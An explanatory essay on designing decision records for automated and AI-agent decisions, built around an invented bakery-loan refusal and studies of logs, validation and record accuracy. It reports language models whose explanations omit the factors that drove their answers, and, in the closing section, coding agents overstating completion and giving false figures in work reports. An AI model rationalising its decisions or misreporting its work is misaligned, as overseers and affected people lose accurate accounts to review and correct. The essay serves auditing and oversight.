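# Decision records for automated decisions: writing them so that an outside reviewer can find missing factors

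## What a decision record is and how factors go missing from it

A decision record is a document in which a decider states, at the time of a decision, what it decided, on what material, under which rule and why. Public authorities have long kept such records of human decisions. The records matter more now that organisations leave decisions to software. A bank's system turns down a loan, a social network's system removes a post, and an AI agent (a language model that can use tools and act without step-by-step instructions) approves a purchase. Months later, an auditor, a regulator or the applicant's lawyer, who took no part in the decision, may have to judge it using only the record and perhaps some of the material behind it.

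An outside reviewer has to work out what the decider considered and what the decider left out. The second is much harder because the record doesn't show what is missing. Some records include a factor list, which names each consideration with its value, its source and its effect on the decision. Others make only a general claim of completeness, such as "all relevant factors were considered". The central question about decision records is whether a factor list is better evidence than a general claim, and the answer depends partly on how factors go missing.

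The earlier idea of reviewability covers the whole life of a system rather than a single decision. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) took it from English administrative law, where judges mostly ask whether a public body reached its decision properly rather than whether the decision was right. They divided automated decision-making into four stages (commissioning the system, building the model, making decisions, and investigating afterwards) and asked what an organisation should record at each. They argued that it should record what actually happens, since daily practice drifts away from written procedure, but not everything, since a reviewer with too much material may see less. They left the format of the records to later work.

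Since then the demand has spread to AI agents. Under the auditability principle in 2026 guidance for agents, authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both while it runs and afterwards. That means logging the agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, including the plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced it. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, but regulators have been vaguer about the format of these records. In *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, Solozobov (2026) reviewed the main legal and standards frameworks and found none that turns its requirements into a concrete data format.

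### The bakery: an invented case

In this invented example, a bakery applies for a $60,000 loan, and the lender's language-model system rejects the application. The lender's policy requires the system to weigh six factors: cash flow, existing debt, payment history, collateral, the length of the lease, and any explanation of unusual losses. The decision record lists only the first four.

The system never retrieved the letter that gives the length of the lease. It read that roadworks explain one loss-making quarter but did not record this. The applicant's postcode influenced the decision, although it is not on the policy's list and is not in the record.

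The outside reviewer knows none of this. The reviewer has only a record that lists four sensible factors and a refusal, plus whatever other material the lender sent.

### Logs, later explanations and records

Most automated systems already keep an event log, a time-ordered list of what the system did. Developers of language-model agents attach small pieces of code that write an entry whenever the agent calls a model or a tool, according to *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies of such agents' logs. A log of the bakery decision might show the system fetching bank statements, running a credit check and issuing a refusal, with a time beside each.

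A reviewer could learn a lot from this and still not know why the bakery got no money. Wang and colleagues treat reasoning as a separate item in a log, which counts as recorded only if the agent's plans or rationales appear explicitly. Prompts, responses and visible actions are not enough. Solozobov makes the same complaint about OpenTelemetry, a common standard for monitoring software, which captures the order of events across a system but neither the rationale for a decision nor the alternatives. Someone who has only the log must reconstruct the choices from that order. *Atlas* (2026), a paper on agents that carry out long research tasks, argues for a representation that shows what the agent chose, what it considered and set aside, and why.

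*Brain API* (2026) gives a rough measure of the difference by comparing the decision record from a new control system for agents with the log of an ordinary admission check, which accepts or rejects a single request and logs the verdict. Of six questions an auditor might ask after the fact, the auditor could answer all six from the record but only two from the log. This score is weaker evidence because the questions come from the same paper as the system that does well on them. The reason for the gap is more persuasive. Two of the questions concern alternatives, and a check that receives only one proposal has none to log.

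If asked afterwards, the system would explain its decision fluently, but the explanation may not reveal what drove the decision. When a language model explains an earlier answer, it runs a separate computation with that answer as input. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees this second computation involves whatever drove the first. The model may build a plausible story from the answer alone. People do this too. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly manipulated.

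There is direct evidence for language models too. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, planted a reason in the chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before its answer) of three open models. The planted reason usually changed the answer. When asked why they gave that answer, the models mostly gave respectable reasons unrelated to the planted one, though one of the three did acknowledge most of the milder planted reasons. A reviewer who has only the explanation cannot tell whether it is honest or made up.

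Brandes (2026) says in *Record Sufficiency* that whoever decides should make the record when issuing the decision. A later record may be accurate, but its reader cannot distinguish it from a rationalisation. Courts apply a similar rule to the reasons public bodies give for their decisions.

Writing the record soon after the decision helps less with a language model than with a committee, however. If the lender's system writes the record one second after reaching its verdict, the writing is still a separate computation, and it may have as little to do with the one that produced the verdict as an explanation given a week later. Writing the record immediately does rule out fitting the reasons to a complaint or audit that arrives afterward.

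Not every automated step needs a decision record. Brandes reserves them for unsettled matters, which neither checking the facts nor mechanically applying an agreed rule would have decided. If the lender's system returns an application because the signature is missing, an event log is enough. The bakery's refusal needs a decision record because the policy requires the system to weigh six factors but gives no formula for weighing them.

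### Three ways to drop a factor

A factor is a fact or consideration that could change the decision. Its relevance depends on the policy or the law, while its influence depends on the system and on what would have happened had the factor been different. English administrative law, as Cobbe and colleagues summarise it, requires the two to match, in that a decision-maker must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. They note that machine learning makes both parts of that rule harder to meet, because a model can rely on proxies (data that stand in for something else) and miss what matters. A postcode, for example, can stand in for the income or ethnicity of a neighbourhood.

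A dropped factor, then, is a relevant or influential factor that is missing from the record. The bakery case contains one of each kind.

The system never considered the lease, so the decision itself is defective. The record may still be accurate, since a true list of what the system considered would not include the lease. Correcting the record would not help the bakery, because somebody would have to find the letter and decide again.

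The system considered the roadworks but did not record them. The decision may have been sound on this point, but the reviewer cannot know, because the system might have accepted the explanation and refused for other reasons, or might have given it no weight. The reviewer also cannot tell that the system considered the roadworks but not the lease, because both are missing from the record.

The postcode influenced the decision without being named. There is good reason to think this happens in practice. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested language models on loan approvals, among other tasks, and found factors that shifted decisions but did not appear in the models' reasoning. Language proficiency was one such factor for Gemini 2.5 Flash and two of Google's Gemma models. Grok 4.1 Fast showed no unmentioned biases on the loan task, but largely because most demographic factors did appear in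 its reasoning. The biases were still there. Naming an improper factor does not remove its influence, but it does let a reviewer object to it.

Checking the bakery's record against the policy will not lead a reviewer to the postcode, because the policy does not list it. The postcode's absence from the record also proves nothing by itself. *What Would Falsify It?* points out that when a transcript omits a cause, the model may or may not have used it.

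Suppose the lender had added "all relevant factors were considered" to the record. That would have been false about the lease and true about the roadworks. It would have been no use for the postcode, because the lender could have considered every relevant factor and still used an irrelevant one.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

People mean quite different things when they call a record "good". Brandes separates four properties, which matters because different people can judge each one, and in some cases no one can.

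| Property | What it means | Who can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance | The record has the required fields, they are filled, and they agree with one another | Software, from the record alone |
| Adequacy | The answers are specific enough for a reader to explain, limit, repeat and challenge the decision | A reader |
| Fidelity | The record's account of the decision is true | Someone with evidence from outside the record |
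| Merits | The decision was right | Someone who examines the decision itself, with the record as a guide |

Conformance to a format is easy to check but proves little about what a record contains. Brandes took a format for decision records, emptied every field as far as the format allowed, and ran the standard validation, which accepted a record with no claim, no rule, no reasons and no route of challenge. A stricter check that rejects empty fields is only slightly better. Among 25 real statements that online platforms had filed to explain their restrictions on content or accounts, Brandes found one with the word "VIDE" in the required field for the facts, which is French for "empty" but would pass the stricter check.

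Whether a check catches the factors missing from the bakery's record depends largely on how the lender designed the form. If the form has a single box for "factors considered", a record that lists only four factors passes. If it has a separate box for each of the six factors in the policy, software would flag the two blanks at once, but neither form would have a box for the postcode.

Someone has to read a record to judge whether it is adequate. Brandes lists ten questions that an adequate record should answer, and acknowledges that the five example records shipped with the format, also Brandes's own work, pass every check but fail when read. Because they came from a template, the records for a dispute over a data label and the admission of a piece of software give the same route of challenge, word for word. Another of the five applies a rule about clinical trials that depends on when enrolment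 began, but lists no evidence of that date. As in the lease problem, the record omits a fact needed to apply the rule, and only a reader who knows the rule will notice.

Even a careful reader can't check a record's fidelity from the record alone. Brandes wrote a false record of a labelling decision, changing a dissenting vote to agreement and calling the result unanimous. It passed all the checks and read well. Only comparing it with a log that the decider did not write would expose the change. An invented record can't show how often real records are false, but one example is enough to establish the limit. Any procedure that looks only at the record must give the same verdict on a true record and a false one of the same form. The bakery's record also fails on fidelity, because it gives an untrue account of what drove the decision even though each of its four entries may be accurate.

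A record can be adequate and true even when the decision is wrong. In another of Brandes's constructed cases, a system applies the clinical-trial rule to a change made before the study had started. The record truthfully lists the rule and the dates, so a reader can apply the rule to the dates and see the mistake. Conversely, the bakery's cash flow may be so weak that neither the lease nor the roadworks would have saved the application, in which case the refusal was right but the record is still defective. A reviewer who discovers a dropped factor therefore has grounds to have the lender reconsider the application, but does not yet know whether the bakery should have had the money.

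## Writing the record

A lender can prevent some omissions, and expose others, by the way it writes its records. The bakery's record, written out in full, might look like this:

> Application for $60,000: refused. Rule: small business lending policy. Factors considered: cash flow, existing debt, payment history, collateral. Reason: the application does not meet our lending criteria. Contact for queries: the responsible team.

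Every field in the record is filled, so software that checks only for blanks would accept it, but the bakery's owner could do almost nothing with it. Writing a better record starts before anyone opens the application.

### Fixing the list of factors first

The lender first lists the factors that every loan decision record must address. This is easy here because the policy names six. In other settings, someone has to draw the list from a statute, a contract or earlier decisions.

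The list of factors has to be written before the case arrives. A decider who writes it after reading the application may unintentionally choose factors that favour one result, and a reviewer who sees only the finished list can't tell whether this happened. The record should also name the version of the list that applied, since the lender may add a factor next year. In *TRACE*, Chang and Chang (2026) do this with their schema (a machine-readable definition of a record's fields) for the reasoning of AI agents. They add or retire fields only in a new numbered version, and every record names the version its writer followed.

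Fixed lists can leave out relevant factors. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) borrow Agre's 1993 argument about the computer tracking of work. To track an activity, an organisation first breaks it into units that a computer can record, and those units may oversimplify the activity or miss parts of it. The lender's six boxes, for example, have no place for the supermarket about to open next door to the bakery. Adding a row for "any other factor" solves most of this problem, as long as the six fixed rows stay. If the form had only the open row, the lease could be left out as easily as before.

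### Ten questions for the whole record

Besides the factors, a reader needs to know who decided, under what rule, and what to do about a mistake. Brandes derives ten questions from four things a reader should be able to do with a record: explain the outcome, bound it (know what it may be relied on for), re-derive it, and challenge it.

| Question | Uses that need the answer | In the bakery's case |
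|---|---|---|
| 1. What did someone assert, and who? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | The bakery's claim that it qualifies for $60,000 |
| 2. Why was the matter not already settled? | Explain, bound | The policy has six factors and no formula |
| 3. What material did the decider use? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | Bank statements, credit report, valuation |
| 4. Who or what decided? | Explain, challenge | The model, or a person who adopted its output |
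| 5. Which rule applied, and how? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | The lending policy, factor by factor |
| 6. What status resulted, where, and for how long? | All four | Refusal of this application only |
| 7. What does the status not establish? | Bound | That the bakery is insolvent |
| 8. What must stay true for the status to hold? | Bound, challenge | The statements cover all the bakery's accounts |
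| 9. Can a reader re-derive the decision, and which parts not? | Re-derive | A second run may weigh the factors differently |
| 10. On what grounds can someone challenge it, and where? | Challenge | New evidence, sent to a named desk |

Brandes justifies each of the ten questions with a removal test, which checks whether a reader would lose any of the record's four uses if only that question were left unanswered. Without an answer to question 10, for instance, the bakery's owner may fully understand the refusal but not know where to send the landlord's letter. Questions 7, 9 and 10 each support one use, and question 6 supports all four.

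The removal test is an argument about what readers need, and Brandes has not tried the questions on actual readers. Brandes already had a format and wrote the questions with it in mind, so the good fit between the two is not evidence for either. Passing the test shows at most that each question is necessary, not that ten are enough.

The ten questions probably aren't enough to find dropped factors. None of them covers which relevant factors the decider left out, what it looked for and didn't find, or which other outcomes it rejected. A thorough answer to question 5 would reveal the missing lease, because it would have to address all six factors in the policy. But "small business lending policy" also answers question 5, and a reviewer couldn't tell from it that the lease was missing. The factor list therefore needs its own rules.

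### Value, source and effect

Each entry in the factor list should give a value, a source and an effect. An entry for cash flow, for example, should include a figure such as "a surplus of $1,100 a month", which the bakery could correct if it were wrong. The source should be precise enough for someone to open it, so "bank statements, September 2025 to August 2026" is better than "financial records". *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, the open-source foundation FINOS's guidance for financial firms that use AI agents, also calls for the time of each input and some indication of its quality.

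The simplest way to record a factor's effect is to give its direction and rough strength, such as "strongly against". The lender's policy has no formula, so any numerical weights would be the model's invention, even though they would look more rigorous. It is more useful to add the condition under which the decision would have been different. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) includes such conditions in the records of a simulated warehouse robot. When the robot stops for a worker 1.5 metres away, its record gives the estimated collision risk, 0.70, and adds that the robot would have slowed down instead at two metres or more, and carried on if the risk had been below 0.2. A planner that compares readings with set limits can calculate such conditions, but a language model that offers one is predicting its own behaviour. The lender should therefore mark the model's condition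 as untested until someone has changed the figure and run the case again.

Fixed fields are easier to check than free text. Software can spot an empty field and compare the same field across thousands of records, and a reviewer always knows where to look for the lease. Free text can hold a reason that nobody foresaw when designing the form, but in practice people often use it to avoid giving a reason. Brandes read 25 platform statements from an EU public database whose form has a text field for why the restricted item fell under the rule. In 18 of them, no text anywhere gave a reason. Most of these repeated the rule or category, or described the review process. One of the better statements gave a fact specific to the item, reporting that a browser extension had requested two named permissions that it did not use.

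The sample was small, and a language model coded it and Brandes checked the coding. On a stricter reading of what counts as a reason, the 18 becomes 24. Either figure suggests combining fixed fields for the value, source and effect with a short text field for the reasoning, with an instruction to name something specific to the case.

The lender must also choose between recording every factor and recording only the decisive ones. The shorter list is quicker to read, and too much material can hide what matters. But with only the decisive factors listed, the reviewer can't tell whether a missing factor was unimportant or forgotten, as happened with the roadworks and the lease. I would record all the required factors and any others that affected the decision, with a few words for the minor ones. A separate list of everything the system received, used or not, takes little extra work.

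### Factors set aside and information not found

When a decider considers a required factor and gives it no weight, the entry should give a reason specific enough that a reviewer could show it to be wrong. A reviewer can check "Sales began to fall in February, before the roadworks started in April" against the February bank statement, whereas "The explanation was not persuasive" could be written about any applicant. In one of Brandes's example records, about a disputed label in a dataset, the entry keeps the dissenting annotator's vote and names the criterion that outweighed it, so a later reader can see that the label was a close call.

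An empty box in the record can mean that the system searched and found nothing, that it never searched, or that the factor doesn't apply. The form should require the writer to say which, and to list the places searched if the system found nothing. For example, if the record shows that the system looked for the lease only in the application folder, a reviewer knows to try the letters folder.

Chang and Chang's schema has separate fields for missing evidence, objections and the tests that a claim failed. It also allows a verdict of "defer", which must specify the missing evidence. They illustrate this with an invented flood rescue. A model confidently predicts that a rescue plan will succeed, but its own scores show that the situation is unfamiliar. The system puts the plan on hold, requests a drone observation, adds a revision to the record and approves a different route. No experiment backs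 the example, but the option is still worth copying, because a system that can only approve or refuse has to treat a missing lease either as irrelevant or as evidence against the bakery.

### Rejected alternatives

A loan decision usually has more than two possible outcomes. The lender could offer a smaller sum, ask for a guarantor, or wait for a document. The record should list the options the system actually weighed and the reason it rejected each one it didn't choose. In a sample record from *Brain API*, a system chooses a tool to summarise regulatory data and rejects two others, one because its trust level is too low and the other because it would process the data in the wrong region. FINOS asks for the same thing when an agent chooses between tools.

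The audit test in *Brain API* shows what these entries add. The decision record answered six questions, and the admission log answered two. Both show whether the system admitted the request and the reasons for any rejection. Only the decision record also shows which option the system chose, what else it considered, whether another acceptable option existed, and whether the choice follows from the recorded scores. This last check succeeded for all ten decisions tested.

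These questions, which come from the paper itself, are easy to satisfy. *Brain API* defines seven things that a decision record should contain. The prototype's record had three in full and three in part, and it left out the circumstances at the time of the decision, but it still scored six out of six. The check on the choice is similarly limited, because it confirms only that the system picked the highest-scoring option that passed the policy, which would be true even if the scores were nonsense.

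A system that never compared alternatives should leave this part of the record empty and give that as the reason. If the lender's form requires two rejected options for every decision, a language model will supply two even if it never considered them.

### Limits, timing and linked records

People tend to read more into a decision than the decider meant. Another bank might take the refusal as proof that the bakery can't pay its debts. To prevent this, the record should list what the decision does not establish. In one of Brandes's examples, a company clears an image for its own web page, in three countries, for six months. According to the record, this clearance doesn't cover paid advertising on social media, and a file proving where the image came from doesn't give anyone the right to publish it.

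To make sure that the system writes the record when it issues the decision, the lender can either check afterwards that the two times are close or block the decision until the record exists. Brandes's check allows a gap of 24 hours by default, though it relies on a timestamp that the writer supplied. Chang and Chang block the decision with the rule "no durable state change without a record", so the system could not send the refusal until the record had passed validation. This prevents missing records, but it also gives the system, or its operator, a reason to put anything at all in a troublesome field. Corrections go in as dated additions, so that the original entry stays readable.

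FINOS goes further and wants an agent to log its reasoning before it calls a tool. Whether this reasoning can serve as the record depends on how closely it matches what drives the decision, which a later section covers.

A decision may have several stages, with one agent valuing the bakery's equipment, a second checking its credit, and a third deciding. A single record of all the stages is easier to read, and its parts are less likely to get lost. Linked records let each agent report its own work. FINOS recommends them for decisions with many steps, with a note of how one agent's decision influenced another's. But a factor can disappear between stages. For example, the lease might appear in the valuation but not in the final record. A sensible compromise is a final record that readers can understand on its own, with links to the earlier records so they can check it.

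### The bakery's record again

Here is a better record of the same refusal, with invented figures.

> **Decision:** The bakery's application for $60,000 over five years was refused on 14 September 2026 at 10:42.  
> **Decider:** lending model, version 3.2. No person reviewed the result.  
> **Rule:** small business lending policy, version 7, which requires six factors and has no formula for weighing them.

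| Factor | Value | Source | Effect and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash flow | Surplus of $1,100 a month; repayments would be $1,250 | Bank statements, September 2025 to August 2026 | Strongly against |
| Existing debt | $14,000 on an oven loan | Credit report, 10 September | Slightly against |
| Payment history | No missed payment in five years | Credit report, 10 September | In favour |
| Collateral | Van and mixers worth $31,000 | Applicant's valuation | Slightly against |
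| Length of lease | Not found | Searched the application folder only; did not ask the applicant | None |
| Unusual losses | Loss of $6,000 from April to June, which the applicant blames on roadworks | Covering note; council notice | Set aside: sales began to fall in February, before the works started |
| Any other factor | None named | | |

> The lender rejected a $30,000 loan because the new oven costs $52,000. It did not wait for the lease because the cash flow was enough reason to refuse. It received the owner's name, shop address and postcode but did not list them as factors. The decision depends on the statements covering all the bakery's accounts. This record does not establish that the bakery is insolvent, that its lease is short, or that nothing outside the table influenced the result. The lender has kept the inputs and the model version so the decision can be run again, but a second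 run may weigh the factors differently. The bakery can challenge the decision by sending new evidence on any factor to the credit review desk within 30 days, and a person will reopen the case.

The system still hasn't read the landlord's letter, so the decision is no better than before. But the record now has a row showing that the letter wasn't read, and the owner can fix this by sending a copy.

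The roadworks entry changes more, because the surplus of $1,100 a month is an average over twelve months that include the loss. The nine months outside April to June average about $2,100, well above the repayments. So the refusal rests largely on the system's reason for setting the roadworks aside, which a reviewer can test by looking at the sales for February. The poor record made "cash flow" and "collateral" look equally important and did not mention the roadworks. The better record also casts doubt on its own account of the alternatives, since cash flow was enough to refuse only if the roadworks don't explain the loss.

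The postcode is the hardest of the three to find. No row lists it as a factor, because the system did not report it as one. But the list of unused material shows that the system had the postcode, which gives a reviewer a reason to test whether it affected the decision.

The remaining differences make the record usable. The version numbers let someone find the policy and the model that applied when the decision was made, and the record now names a desk and a deadline instead of "the responsible team". A dishonest lender could still fill in the same table with false entries.

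### What validation would catch

A lender with thousands of records will want software to check them. The most common check, schema validation, compares a record with the definition of its format. Brandes measured how much this check can detect by making 164 copies from three complete records and damaging each copy in one way.

| Damage | Copies | Rejected by schema validation |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a property that every record must have | 51 | 51 |
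| Empty a field that answers one of the ten questions | 60 | 0 |
| Delete a field required for that type of decision | 23 | 0 |
| Make two parts of the record disagree | 30 | 0 |

Validation caught every copy in the first group but none of the other 113. The third group is the most similar to the case of the bakery's missing lease. The general format requires a section for details specific to the type of decision, but it doesn't specify which details a loan or a clinical trial requires.

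The study provides little evidence of how often validation fails in practice. Brandes wrote the format, the three synthetic records and the defects, and chose the last three kinds of damage so that the format would still allow them. The overall detection rate of 51 in 164 therefore reflects only how many copies of each kind Brandes made. Together with validation, the three stricter checks that Brandes added caught all 164 because Brandes designed them for these kinds of damage, so that result also provides little evidence of how they would perform in practice.

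The emptied record described earlier, which passed validation, is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on how many defects of each kind Brandes chose. The remaining content was mostly identifiers, dates and terms from fixed lists. The record was still marked as allowing a reader to re-derive the decision, although it contained no instructions for doing so.

A lender can do better with little effort by writing its own rules into the software. It can require a row for each of the six factors, reject a row with no value unless the writer has marked it "not found" or "not applicable", and check that every source cited in the table appears in the list of material received. These checks would have stopped the poor record, but they would not detect a vague or false reason.

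### How the published formats compare

The published formats differ mainly in what they record. The ICO's *Documentation*, advice from the UK's data protection regulator, is mostly about the system. It suggests that an organisation record where its data came from, which other designs it considered and why it rejected them, and how each version of the model differs from the last. A reviewer of the bakery's refusal would need some of this, for example to learn why the lender gave the model postcodes. This information belongs in one document about the system, which every decision record can refer to.

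| Format | What it records | Strongest on | No dedicated place for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandes | One decision on an unsettled matter | Limits, conditions, route of challenge | Rejected alternatives; failed searches |
| Chang and Chang | One piece of an agent's reasoning | Objections, missing evidence, failed tests | Duration, limits, route of challenge |
| *Brain API* | One choice among options | Rejected options and reasons | Limits, route of challenge |
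| FINOS | An agent's decisions and actions | Reasons for choosing tools and settings | Failed searches; limits |
| ICO | Mainly a system's design and use | Data sources, rejected designs | A set list of factors for each decision |
| EU platform database | One restriction on content or an account | Facts, rule, scope, duration | Why the matter was open; route of challenge |

No format in the table covers every step, so the bakery's better record combines parts of several. The EU database lacks appeal information because the public copy of the statement has no field for it, even though platforms must tell the affected user how to appeal. A reviewer who works from a public copy should check what the full version contains before calling anything missing.

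Scores for these formats also need careful reading. Temel reports that 98.1% of the robot's decisions were reconstructable, meaning that an independent engineer could work out the action, the alternatives and the reason. No engineer tried to do this. The score comes from a formula that checks whether the log contains an entry for each of the three, so it tests conformance. The paper also counts 23 incomplete records out of 500, which would put the score at 95.4%.

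### What it costs

Storing records of loan decisions costs very little. Temel estimates two to five kilobytes for each of the robot's decisions. At that size, 100,000 robots that each make ten decisions a second would produce more than 30 petabytes in six months, but a lender that makes a thousand decisions a day would need about five megabytes a day. Writing the records costs more because a language model has to generate the extra text, and FINOS warns that detailed reasoning adds significantly to the bill. It therefore sets out four levels of record: almost nothing, a log of what happened, a log that also gives the reasons, and a full audit trail for high-risk transactions. The ICO likewise expects less detail from a system that recommends films than from one used in recruitment.

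A more complete record creates a greater privacy risk. The better record contains more about the bakery's finances than the poor one, so anyone who steals it learns more. FINOS accepts that for some low-stakes uses the risk of a leak outweighs the value of an audit, in which case the organisation should keep a written account of that choice. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, and ten of them raised privacy and consent rules as an obstacle to automatic recording. The lender can reduce the problem by keeping a full record for the applicant and the reviewer and a shorter one for everyone else, and should mark in the shorter one what has been left out.

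Staff may also resist record-keeping. In the same survey, 23 people reported that employees had tried to avoid or push back against it. But of the 58 who reported that record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 thought the change was positive. One described colleagues becoming more serious about documenting what was relevant. The respondents came from an online panel and most had no more than five years' experience, so the exact proportions may not carry over to a bank.

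The text in the records tends to become uniform over time, like the template wording in Brandes's example records. Checking a single record would not catch this, but software can find it by comparing records. If 400 refusals from the lender's system give the identical reason, "insufficient trading history", someone should read a few of those cases.

Compulsory fields cause a different problem because people fill them with whatever the software will accept. In one of the platform statements that Brandes read, the writer admitted that the team did not know the date of the content and had entered the date of the decision so that the upload would go through. If the form had accepted "unknown", the team would not have needed to enter a false date.

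## What a named factor proves that a general claim does not

A writer can always put something in a field, so a reviewer needs a way to judge how much an entry proves. The standard measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the entry if what it reports is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if what it reports is false. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds that the report is true by ten, while a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged because the entry is equally likely either way.

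### The lease in numbers

Suppose the reviewer wants to know whether the lender's system considered the length of the bakery's lease. All the numbers in this example are invented. Before opening the record, the reviewer thinks there is a 70% chance that it did. In 1,000 similar refusals, the reviewer would expect the system to have considered the lease in 700 and missed it in 300.

Suppose also that "all relevant factors were considered" appears on 98% of the lender's records, whether or not the system looked at the lease. The sentence will then be on 686 of the 700 records where the system looked at the lease and 294 of the 300 where it didn't. That makes 980 records with the sentence, and the system looked at the lease in 70% of them. This is the same percentage as for all 1,000 records, so the sentence doesn't help the reviewer tell whether the system looked at the lease.

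A specific mention of the lease is stronger evidence than a general claim. Suppose the system mentions the lease in 80% of the 700 cases where it considered it and in 8% of the 300 cases where it didn't. That gives 560 true mentions and 24 false ones, so a reviewer who sees a mention can be about 96% sure that the system considered the lease. If the record doesn't mention the lease, the chance is about 34%, compared with 70% across all cases.

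| What the reviewer sees | How often, if the system considered the lease | How often, if it did not | Likelihood ratio | Chance that it considered the lease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General claim | 98% | 98% | 1 | 70% |
| Lease mentioned | 80% | 8% | 10 | 96% |
| Lease not mentioned | 20% | 92% | 0.22 | 34% |
| Lease mentioned by a model that recites the policy | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 76% |
| Lease not mentioned by that model | 20% | 40% | 0.5 | 54% |

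Even so, a record that doesn't mention the lease is only a reason to ask about it. In the example, 416 records don't mention the lease, and in 140 of those cases the system considered it but didn't write it down, as happened with the roadworks. A compulsory row for the lease would make an omission stronger evidence. If the system then left the row blank in only 1% of the cases where it had considered the lease, and false mentions stayed at 8%, a blank row would lower the chance that it had considered the lease to about 2%.

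Naming a factor is good evidence that it was considered only to the extent that it is hard to name without having looked, as the last two rows of the table show. A language model usually has the lender's policy in its instructions, and the policy names the lease, so the model can write a sentence about the lease without opening the landlord's letter. If it does so in 60% of the cases where it never considered the lease, a mention raises the chance that it did consider the lease to only about 76%.

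The main reason to require a value is that it is hard to get right without reading the source. A model can easily write "length of lease considered" without the landlord's letter, but "31 months left, landlord's letter of 3 June" is much harder. Suppose a model that has read the letter gives the right figure 75% of the time, and a model that hasn't read it does so 1% of the time. If the reviewer starts out thinking there is a 60% chance that the model read the letter, a correct figure raises that chance above 99%. But the reviewer has to open the letter to check the figure, because a made-up number looks just as good on the page.

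To measure the rate of false mentions, the lender can take 100 old applications, remove the letter about the lease from each, run them through the system and count how many of the new records still discuss the lease as if the letter had been included.

A general claim also asserts much more than it seems to, because it covers all six factors in the policy. If each factor has a 70% chance of having been considered and the six are independent, the chance that the system considered all of them is about 12%, and the general claim does not raise it. If a specific mention of each factor raised its chance to 96%, the chance for all six would be about 78%. Real factors are not independent, though. A system that skips the letters folder will miss everything in it, and a model that recites one factor from the policy probably recites the others, so the six mentions are weaker evidence than six independent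 ones would be.

The general claim could be useful evidence if the lender's software added it only after confirming that the system had opened every required document, because it would then seldom appear when the system had missed the lease. But the evidence would come from the software's check, so the record might as well list what the software checked. A manager who has to sign the claim may also take more care, and someone can hold the manager to it later. The next section covers how much weight courts and regulators give to such claims.

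### What doctors wrote and what they did

To find out how closely claims match conduct, someone has to watch the work and then read the record. Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) did this in hospitals for *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, following nine trainee emergency doctors through 180 patient encounters. They recorded audio and noted each step of the physical examination. The doctors thought the study was about how they spent their time.

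Part of an emergency doctor's note covers the symptoms the doctor asked about, grouped into 14 body systems such as the heart or the skin. The doctor can name every system, or name some and write that all the others were negative, which is a general claim of completeness. American rules tied payment to documentation, so doctors had a reason to write a lot.

The recordings confirmed 707 of the 1,304 systems that the doctors named, or 54%. When the researchers also counted the stock phrase as a claim about all 14 systems, they could confirm only 755 of 1,961. By subtraction, the recordings confirmed 48 of the 657 systems that only the stock phrase covered, or about 7%.

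Part of that gap arises because doctors tend to name the systems that came up and leave the rest to the stock phrase, so the phrase covers the systems they were least likely to have asked about. A reviewer can still conclude that something covered only by the general claim probably didn't happen. Use of the phrase also had very little relation to how thorough the doctor had been. Doctors discussed a median of five systems when they used it and four when they named every system directly.

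Naming didn't do well either, at 54%, and the physical examinations were similar, with 760 of 1,429 systems confirmed. The total of 1,429 excludes 272 systems whose entries described nothing an observer could have seen the doctor do. For example, "lungs clear to auscultation" implies that the doctor used a stethoscope, but "respirations unlabored" could describe any patient who was breathing normally.

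Unsupported entries were more common for examinations less relevant to the patient's complaint. When patients had abdominal, urinary or genital complaints, the observers found no support for 3 of 55 recorded examinations of that region, compared with 27 of 33 recorded examinations of the ears, nose and throat. A reader could therefore mostly trust entries about the patient's complaint, but had little reason to trust peripheral entries in the same note.

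All nine doctors came from one training programme, and three others withdrew their data when they learned the study's real purpose. The observers may also have missed some quick checks, although the researchers resolved doubtful cases in the doctors' favour when counting symptoms. The percentages show how often an entry turned out to be true, like the last column of the lease table, and are not likelihood ratios.

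Even when a checklist names every item in advance, staff can tick items that were not done. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared the ticks in patients' electronic records with video of 45 gynaecological operations at a Copenhagen hospital. On average, the records showed 89% of the checklist's 28 items as complete, but the video showed 47%. Staff had ticked "presentation of team" in 96% of the operations, but the researchers saw the team introduce itself in 7%.

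The staff were more careful than the 47% suggests. The researchers counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right stage, and staff sometimes checked equipment silently or counted the sponges too early. That doesn't explain the missing introductions, which have to be spoken. Ticking an item takes the same effort whether or not anyone has done the check, so a ticked item is more like the model's restatement of the lender's policy than a lease entry with a figure and a source.

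### Completion claims by AI agents

AI agents overclaim in much the same way. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations between developers and coding agents to check 435 of the agents' reports against logs of the work. It found that 37% of the reports contained at least one claim that the logs contradicted or did not support.

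They also classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong. Overstated completeness was the most common of the eleven types, with 110 claims. In one case, an agent changed a single form and announced "All changes are in place", although other controls on the same page still used the old text boxes.

Specific claims were sometimes false as well. Another agent reported that the number of pending tasks had risen from 6 to 14. When the user asked how that had happened, the agent listed the files again and found that the correct number was 10. A specific claim helps an attentive reader by providing something to question, as the wrong figure did here. The 339 claims can't show whether specific claims are false less often than general ones, because they include only errors that users noticed and agents admitted.

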